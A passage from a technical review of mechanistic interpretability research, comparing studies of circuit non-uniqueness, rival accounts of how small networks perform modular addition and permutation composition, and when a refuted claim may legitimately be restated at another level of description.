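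Standardising one choice would not solve the problem. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the overall rate from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. The study covers one model and one task.

### Circuits that differ in structure but not in performance

The median pair of circuits in that study shared only 4 per cent of their connections. But circuits with little overlap can still share a mechanism, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was copying, in which a model given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, or 75 in all.

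Circuits for different word-frequency bands shared 76 per cent of their connections on average in the smallest model but 37 per cent in the largest. Two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

To compare what the circuits do, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. These additions improved performance on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. Additions specialised for rare words, for example, would be expected to help mainly with rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar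 results.

They also checked that these tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules in these six models overlapped by only 21 per cent, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, because the tests could have shown specialisation.

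Circuits transferred imperfectly between word-frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right 92 per cent of the time on more common words, but circuits for more common words were right only 72 per cent of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

They also report an interchange test, which is weaker evidence. Activations from prompts with rare words worked just as well in prompts with common words, and vice versa. But they measured this at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three models and a late layer in the other two. By that point a model has mostly computed its answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had computed it differently for rare and common words.

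### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of examples, which is hardly more than chance would produce given how often each circuit is right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 out of a possible 1.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
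|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | five Pythia models |
| Task | choosing between two names | copying a word; subject–verb agreement |
| What varied | seven analytic choices | word frequency and the sample of words |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51 to 95 per cent, rising with size | 88 to 96 per cent on average for copying, in the four larger models |
| Measure of interchangeability | agreement on single examples, corrected for chance | accuracy on inputs from other conditions |
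| Result | 0.015 | 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit carries over |

The accuracy of the circuits explains part of the difference. A third of the GPT-2 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small had roughly chance accuracy. They were included partly because a circuit can pass on comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing it does, without being able to do the task alone. More than half of the surviving circuits had passed on this metric. Circuits with chance accuracy do not belong to a class of equally good explanations, so their disagreement is not evidence that no such class exists.

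The larger GPT-2 circuits were much more accurate, but their corrected agreement never rose above 0.047 at any size. Raw agreement reached 92 per cent at the top end. However, two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$$

of examples even if their errors are unrelated. The same arithmetic applies to the Pythia circuits. Makou and colleagues report that pairs agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, and unrelated errors at accuracies between 88 and 96 per cent would produce agreement of about 79 to 92 per cent. That agreement therefore doesn't show that the circuits make the same mistakes, which would have been better evidence for a shared mechanism than equal accuracy.

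The two papers don't contradict each other. The Pythia circuits were all found with one search method and worked about equally well whichever words were used to find them, while the GPT-2 circuits were found with many methods and thresholds and often differed in how well they worked. Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery methods sample from a class of valid circuits. That can't be true of the whole GPT-2 collection, but it could be true of the accurate circuits in it. To find out, researchers would have to apply both designs to the same model and task, keep only circuits above a set accuracy, and compare their errors. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the Pythia study, using the task with two names, but has not yet run it.

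Accurate circuits for the same task can also share few connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task, penalising overlap with a circuit they had already found. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, and the two shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time.

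One of Chen and colleagues' results counts against their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model. Removing either circuit lowered the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, although more than 90 per cent of the other circuit was still in place. If the two circuits worked independently, the remaining one should still have been able to perform the task. Both may depend on the 96 connections they share, or the rest of the model may interfere once one circuit is removed. The experiment shows only that each circuit is sufficient when isolated.

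### Disjoint groups of neurons

Demonstrations on larger models often use a group of neurons chosen for one question. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it. The study used three smaller pretrained models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to identify Simba to arrive at Scar.

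For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and the question.

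In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer: 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, measured by how far the right answer's logit exceeded the intermediate answer's. They existed in 13 of 15 cases when this lead was below 4 (odds of about 55 to 1), compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen and describes the comparison as exploratory. Yavuz also identified the pairs from the logits alone, without checking the text the model would write.

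A single mechanism can produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Only the lead differs between the two cases. In the real models, the neurons' combined effect was roughly the sum of their individual effects, though usually somewhat smaller. So the disjoint subsets refute the claim that particular neurons in the group are necessary for the change, but they may be different portions of one gradual effect.

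### Living with rival explanations

A researcher can avoid claiming too much by describing only the equivalence class of explanations that pass the same tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that the "true" variables in an identifiability proof only mark which distinctions the evidence can support, and need not be concepts that the model has. The researcher may still be able to claim a good deal, because some quantities may be identifiable when others are not, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes. For example, all 85 XOR circuits give the same output for every input, even though they contain different neurons. For the Pythia models, the corresponding claim would be about the connections that most of the circuits share.

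The members of a class can also share very little. In 20 searches on the task with two names, Chen and colleagues found circuits that used 7,382 different connections in total, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. Researchers also have to fix the level of detail at which they compare explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if they may pick any level, two explanations are equivalent whenever they have the same outputs. Even the two XOR formulas would then count as the same explanation, much as unrestricted alignment maps let every algorithm fit.

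Preferring the simplest explanation would rule some out, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one remained in their networks. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an entirely different one. The smallest circuit may also work differently from the full model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with just three connections, from the input through the first feed-forward network and head 10.7 to the output, that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the tiny circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all the words about equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" would fall further, favouring the correct answer, "Mary". The head behaves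 differently in the full model, where other components direct its attention.

Where possible, it is better to find an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, the neuron that holds $a + b$ has the value 2 on the input (1, 1), and an experimenter could replace this with 1, its value on (0, 1). If the neuron means "a or b", the output should stay the same, because "a or b" is true for both inputs. A change would refute that reading. Many of the 45,543 circuit interpretations might fail such a test, because the criterion they passed involved no interventions on the neurons. But the 159 places for an algorithm had already passed every interchange, so this experiment can't reduce them to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for any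 component it leaves out.

The choice of replacement values can also distinguish rival explanations in a pretrained model. Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's lead for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. The neurons might have carried information about the particular city, or a constant signal that later layers depend on. When Yavuz instead gave the neurons their values from questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed. This is strong evidence for the constant signal, which a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

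If no experiment separates the rival explanations, it may be reasonable to keep several. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants the model to answer "Simba" can use any group of neurons that has this effect, but someone who wants to remove an ability needs to know whether other components would still provide it. Differences in purpose don't justify every disagreement, though. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations even when they held the purpose fixed. Similarly, if one analyst tells an auditor that a model makes its choice in early layers and another tells the same auditor that it does so in late layers, they are giving conflicting answers to the same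 question.

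## Were the rival accounts of modular addition refuted or reconciled?

Modular addition wraps around to 0 on reaching a fixed number $p$, the modulus. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and it has only $p^2$ possible inputs, so researchers can check an account of such a network against every input. They still disagreed about how the networks do the task, and a similar dispute arose over the related task of combining permutations.

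### Adding two angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

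According to their account, the trained network works as follows.

1. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$ this is a clock face. With $k = 5$ the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on.
2. It adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
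3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 when $c$ is right.
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer that is wrong by one would still score 0.998. With several frequencies, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

The network used five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine. The account therefore predicts ten directions in the activations of the feed-forward network, along each of which the activations vary as a sine or cosine wave in $a + b$. The predicted waves explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along these directions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

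Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training. They took earlier versions of the network and kept only the five frequencies that the finished network uses. The loss measured this way began to fall well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, so the mechanism formed gradually even though behaviour changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages, so they can't use these measures to discover a mechanism that is still forming.

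### Averaging two positions

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza. It places numbers on the same circles but averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. With $x = 2\pi ka/p$ and $y = 2\pi kb/p$, the coordinates of the average are

$$\frac{\cos x + \cos y}{2} = \cos\frac{x-y}{2}\,\cos\frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad \frac{\sin x + \sin y}{2} = \cos\frac{x-y}{2}\,\sin\frac{x+y}{2}.$$

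The second factor gives a direction that depends on $a + b$. The first gives the distance from the centre,

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|.$$

On a clock face ($p = 12$, $k = 1$), the average of 3 and 1 lies towards 2, and the average of 9 and 7 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is 4 on a clock, and doubling 2 or 8 also gives 4. The average of any pair with this sum lies on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the average. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

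The average of the points for 3 and 1 is 0.87 from the centre, because $a - b = 2$ and $\cos 30° = 0.87$. For 7 and 1, $a - b = 6$ and the distance is $\cos 90° = 0$. The average for 8 and 2 is also at the centre, so this circle gives the same average for both pairs even though one sums to 8 and the other to 10. In the Clock, one circle contributes the same amount to the right answer's logit for every pair, whereas in the Pizza the contribution is proportional to the distance from the centre, so it should depend on $a - b$.

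Zhong and colleagues tested this on two one-layer transformers with $p = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which mixes the two numbers' vectors in the same way whatever the numbers are.

| Test | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to its spread among all pairs | high | low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
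| Similarity of the effects of small changes to the first and second numbers' vectors (1 = identical) | below 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with only one circle left | independent of $a-b$ | fails at certain values of $a-b$ | did not vary with $a-b$ | fell to zero at certain values, 32.8% overall |

When single circles were isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of the network with constant attention, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. These results refute the claim that this network uses the Clock, and therefore the general claim that all networks trained on modular addition use it.

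The Pizza results don't refute the account of the original network. The ablations in that account are weak evidence for the Clock, since a Pizza network also depends on a few frequencies and would fail without them. The fit to waves in $a + b$ is more informative. In a pure Pizza network, the variation with $a - b$ would limit that fit to $8/\pi^2$, or about 81 per cent of the variance, but the fit measured in the original network is 93 to 98 per cent.

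To see which networks use which algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention at various points between constant and ordinary. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. After several tries, the researchers also found a Pizza in a very wide network with ordinary attention, so the architecture didn't fully determine the algorithm. They suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles acting as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

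Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that counted as circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. But the criterion required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves. If two circles are equally large, these directions can mix their frequencies, so a network could use circles and still fail the criterion.

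### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. Combining with one member can always be undone by combining with another. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects form another group, $S_5$. Its operation is to apply one permutation after another, and the order matters.

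*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a version of the Clock for every finite group. In this account, the network represents each element of the group as a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Its hidden layer multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$. For each possible answer $c$, the network then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes $c$ and computes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, twice the Clock's score.

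A group has several basic systems of matrices, called irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues studied a network trained on $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, and found that two of these representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits. One, the sign representation, records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, records where each object goes. When the researchers removed the part of the logits that these two did not explain, the loss did not change. Networks with different random seeds learned different representations. The researchers took this as evidence that networks trained alike do not always learn the same circuits, but they maintained that all the networks used the same algorithm.

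*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. In this account, neurons detect where a permutation sends individual objects. The permutations that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group contained in the larger one. Applying two permutations in turn sends object 1 to place 5 if the first sends it to some place $m$ and the second sends whatever is at $m$ to place 5.

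A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. For the first permutation it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where object 1 goes. For the second it receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place's object moves to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match. A ReLU neuron fires only when the sum is positive, so if it fires, the combined permutation doesn't send object 1 to place 5. Another neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. Similar neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place can rule out every wrong answer.

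For the standard representation, both accounts predict the same logits. The trace is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. The number of cosets of this kind that contain both $ab$ and $c$ equals that number of objects. The fit to the logits, which Chughtai and colleagues offered as evidence for matrix multiplication, therefore supports the coset account equally well.

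The accounts differ about the hidden layer. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that this layer multiplies matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They did find that the inputs to most neurons were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on $S_5$.

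Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account with interventions. On this account the two numbers have to cancel, so reversing the sign of both should do no harm, while reversing just one should ruin the result. Accuracy was 100 per cent when both signs were reversed and 0 when only one was. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value, which combines a neuron with its sign-reversed partner, kept accuracy perfect and lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account would not predict this.

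These results refute the claim that the logits fit only the matrix account, but not matrix multiplication itself, since failing to find it doesn't show that it is absent. The original account never specified how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices, so no clear prediction about constant values on cosets followed from it. The account was not established as a claim about the hidden layer.

### An explanation that has to guarantee accuracy

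Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described the individual neurons correctly. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. Neither group had explained how the neurons together produce the right answer.

The new account uses a finite set of vectors $B$ that the matrices of a representation merely shuffle, in the way that the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners. Wu and colleagues call it a ρ-set. For the standard representation of $S_5$, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. There is a neuron for each pair of vectors $v$ and $v'$ in the set. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a possible answer $z$, the neurons' contributions add up to

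$$-\sum_{v,\,v' \in B} v^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^{\top}(v - v')\big],$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix of a permutation and $u$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is right, the matrix in the middle is the identity and $v^{\top}v'$ is largest when $v = v'$. But in that case the ReLU term is zero, so the largest potential penalties vanish. For some representations, Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer always gets the highest score.

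This also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation much more often than another representation whose matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

Wu and colleagues tested whether each account was detailed enough to prove something about a network's accuracy, rather than relying on interventions. A program builds an idealised network from the account and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the next highest. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer's lead exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. An account that leaves important weights unspecified gives a large limit and therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy.

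| Basis of the guarantee, for 100 networks trained on $S_5$ | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average for ρ-sets combines two groups of networks. The guarantee was near 100 per cent for about half of them and zero for most of the rest. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks departed from the ρ-set account, for example by using different vectors $u$ where it requires a single one. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. So the account is false as a claim about all these networks but well supported for about half of them.

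The 0 per cent result for cosets doesn't refute the coset account, because a guarantee can fail simply because its estimates are too cautious. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. But the result does count against the earlier claim to have completely reverse-engineered the networks. The coset account leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias terms.

They also repeated the coset interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the interventions changed the results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the account, passing them is weak evidence for it.

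### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The coset account can't explain Clocks and Pizzas as it stands. The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, and a group with a prime number of members has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so it has no useful cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025), McCracken and colleagues loosened the idea of a coset so that it applies to these numbers.

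They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that remainders can identify a number if the divisors share no factor. Suppose a sum on a clock face leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first condition allows the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows the coset 3, 7 and 11, so the sum is 7.

A wave can pick out such a coset. With $p = 12$ and $k = 3$, the wave has the same value at 3, 7 and 11. With $k = 5$, it has no exact cosets, because 5 and 12 share no common factor. It peaks at 0, is slightly lower at 5 and 7, lower still at 2 and 10, and zero or negative elsewhere. On the $k = 5$ circle, those five numbers sit next to each other in the order 2, 7, 0, 5, 10. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, groups of neurons with different frequencies each pick out approximate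 cosets that contain the right answer, and the output layer combines them. They argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of implementing this algorithm.

Their theorem about where neurons activate assumes that each first-layer neuron is simple, meaning that its input before the ReLU is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-s)}{p} + \cos\frac{2\pi k(b-t)}{p}$$

and that its effect on the logit of $c$ is proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(c-s-t)/p)$. The phases $s$ and $t$ determine where the two waves peak. The theorem states that such neurons fire only on approximate cosets that contain the right answer, and that later neurons fire on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

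The formula also shows how the same kind of neuron can produce both patterns of logits. By the identity used for the Pizza, the strength of the neuron's input depends on

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b-s+t)}{p}\right|.$$

If $s = t$ in every neuron, this is the Pizza's factor, and on a clock face all the neurons receive zero for 7 and 1. A neuron with $s - t = 6$ would receive its strongest input for that pair. If $s - t$ varies widely across neurons, they receive weak input for different pairs, so the effect averages out and the logits hardly depend on $a - b$, just as in a Clock. The tests that separated the two transformers with $p = 59$ therefore don't show that the one with ordinary attention multiplies sines and cosines in its attention layer, since it may instead add waves with more varied phases.

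*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this explanation. According to the paper, the shape of the internal representations depends on how the phases for the two inputs line up, and the Pizza's arrangement is a linear projection of a torus, the surface produced by two independent angles. It also argues that networks for modular addition tend to learn the same arrangement of logits. This doesn't settle how the original network with $p = 113$ works, because Nanda and colleagues reported that two of its attention heads approximately compute products of waves, and a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$ would not need those products.

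### How many frequencies?

The abstract algorithm also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network uses $m$ random frequencies, and we want the right answer's logit to lead every other by more than $\delta m$ with a probability of at least $\rho$ (here a number, not a matrix). McCracken and colleagues proved that it is enough to have

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

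With $p = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Raising $p$ to 12,769, the square of 113, increases the right-hand side to 7.7, so eight are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

The theorem shows that this many frequencies are enough, but it doesn't show that training will find so few. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about $p/2$ frequencies, or 56 when $p = 113$. The authors expected the number of frequencies to grow logarithmically only in networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Growth in proportion to $p$ in those networks would have refuted the prediction. They varied the modulus over several orders of magnitude, using both prime and composite values, and found that a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well in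 Clocks, Pizzas and feed-forward networks. They say they don't know why adding an embedding or a layer causes the change.

In another test, they replaced neurons with fitted waves and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. First-layer neurons fitted well in networks of every depth, and the replacement left accuracy at 100 per cent over a large range of training settings. In feed-forward networks, sums of such waves were also enough for the later layers. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in $a + b$, so the simplest version of the claim does not hold for those networks.

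McCracken and colleagues adopted this account after their first hypothesis failed. They had expected networks with composite moduli to use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem, and early results seemed to support this. But the networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, which is too few for the exact theorem to work. They also learned frequencies without exact cosets, and neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency had them. Networks with a modulus of 66 did favour frequencies with exact cosets, but that is a weaker finding than the original hypothesis.

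### What was refuted at each level

None of the groups disputed that the networks give the right answers. The table separates the claims they made about what happens inside.

| Level | Refuted | Supported | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented variables | Different training runs always learn the same representations of $S_5$. | Many networks for modular addition represent numbers on circles. Neurons in the networks for $S_5$ draw on one representation and are constant on cosets. | All networks for modular addition use circles. |
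| Procedure | All networks for modular addition use the Clock. Composite moduli lead to the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem. | ρ-sets explain about half of the networks trained on $S_5$. | Networks for $S_5$ multiply whole matrices. Cosets alone explain how they find the answer. |
| Components | All first-layer neurons in the networks for $S_5$ follow the ρ-set pattern. | First-layer neurons for modular addition mostly add one wave in $a$ to one in $b$. | Attention does the multiplication in every network with Clock-like logits. |

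The rival accounts of modular addition were partly reconciled. The Clock and the Pizza can both be right about different networks, and both fit the abstract algorithm. The claim that every network uses the Clock remains refuted. The abstract algorithm also predicts less than either account in one respect, because it doesn't specify whether the logits depend on $a - b$.

The reconciliation doesn't yet extend to groups in general. Based partly on the coset result for permutations, McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use cosets or approximate cosets for every group. They had not tested the groups between cyclic groups, the simplest, and full permutation groups. The coset account of $S_5$ also leaves gaps in explaining how the neurons' weights fit together, and approximate cosets don't fill them.

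The abstract account of modular addition assumes that neurons are simple, and an experiment could show that this assumption is false. The theorem about where neurons activate follows from the assumption, so an experiment can't refute the theorem itself. With $p = 59$ and one input fixed, there are $2^{59}$ ways for a neuron to be on or off across the values of the other input. Fewer than 100,000 of these form a single run on the circle of at least one frequency, so an arbitrary neuron would almost never fit. The account also requires that replacing the neuron with the wave doesn't lower accuracy. These restrictions make the account much easier to refute than a causal abstraction with an unrestricted alignment map, which can fit any algorithm for the task.

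Some failures would be less clear evidence against the claim that all networks for modular addition use approximate cosets. A good fit to a logarithmic curve still allows a wide range of frequency counts at any one modulus, and the authors added waves in $a + b$ when the simpler description didn't fit deeper transformers. Networks whose embeddings lie on a line or a more complicated curve would be a harder test. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained did not meet their criterion for it. If replacing the neurons of those networks with fitted waves destroyed their accuracy, the claim would be false.

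## When may a refuted claim be restated at another level?

Evidence refuted the claim that every network trained on modular addition uses the Clock algorithm, and a more abstract account then covered both the Clock and its rival. Restating a claim at another level can be a discovery, but a researcher who may do this after every failure never has to give the claim up, whatever the evidence.

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head marks repeated names, ablates that head, and finds that the model still answers correctly. They can drop the claim or attribute the result to something else.

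| What the researcher blames | Reply | Test of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| the claim | The head doesn't mark repeated names. | |
| the measurement | Later heads made up for the loss. | Hold the later heads at their normal values. The ablation should now do damage. |
| the input range | The head matters only when the two occurrences are far apart. | Try new sentences with long and short gaps. Only the long ones should suffer. |
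| the level | Four heads do the job together. | Ablate all four. The damage should be much greater than for other sets of four. |

Any of these replies could be true, but a researcher who uses one of the last three to keep the claim learns nothing about the model until they run the test for that reply.

### Duhem's problem and Lakatos's answer

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A claim $H$ yields a prediction $P$ only together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. If $P$ fails, all that follows is

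$$\neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n),$$

which means that at least one of them is false. For the attention head, the auxiliary assumptions include that the ablation removed the information, that no later head replaced it, that the test sentences required it, and that one head does the job alone. The failed prediction doesn't tell the researcher which of these to give up.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted in 1970 that scientists may protect a theory by changing its auxiliary assumptions. He called such a change progressive if it predicts something new and at least part of that prediction comes true, and degenerating if it only accommodates known results.

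Astronomy has two well-known examples. In the 1840s Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were no more planets and calculated where another would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Vulcan was still a reasonable proposal because astronomers could look for it, whereas an undetectable planet would have saved the theory without predicting anything.

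Restating a refuted claim at another level needs particular care, because claims at a higher level often rule out less. The claim that some group of heads marks repeated names is almost impossible to refute in GPT-2 small, since all 144 heads together are also a group. In the extreme case, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if the alignment map is unrestricted.

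### Why the original level may be wrong

Researchers usually start with the objects their method finds, such as neurons, heads or dictionary features, and assume the behaviour is organised in terms of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating this assumption as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to carry a variable, a researcher can check whether the rest of the population also carries it. If a pattern across many neurons seems to matter, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

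One of the paper's neuroscience examples shows how a claim's failure can point to a better level. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons in both halves of its anterior lateral motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity moved away from the normal pattern but soon returned to it. So the plan for the movement can't depend only on uninterrupted activity in that half. A revised claim, that each half can restore the other, predicts that the activity won't recover if both are silenced. When the researchers silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended.

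Structure may also be more stable above the level of components. The paper cites Tigges and others (2024) and Merullo and others (2024), who found that a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while its components changed. It also gives the example of dictionary features that vary between training runs but occupy similar subspaces. In such cases, a claim about particular components fails for a reason unrelated to the algorithm, so it would be a mistake to give up the claim about the algorithm too.

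This is a good argument for allowing the level to change, but the paper has no rule for when to stop changing it. After a round of tests, a researcher may keep the original level, move to a more abstract one, or conclude that several levels each capture part of the mechanism. One of these options is always available, so the principles can't by themselves distinguish a discovery about the mechanism from an attempt to rescue a refuted claim. The paper does ask researchers to derive predictions that distinguish rival accounts of a component's role, and applying the same requirement to a change of level would make that change testable.

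### Bars set in advance

The opposite policy is to fix the claim and its threshold before the analysis. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical "bars" in advance for a transformer of about 104,000 parameters. The network reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at each position, the current bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. McCann set the bars because a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

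| What the bar compares | Threshold | First network | Four further networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed |
| weights, after alignment (mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
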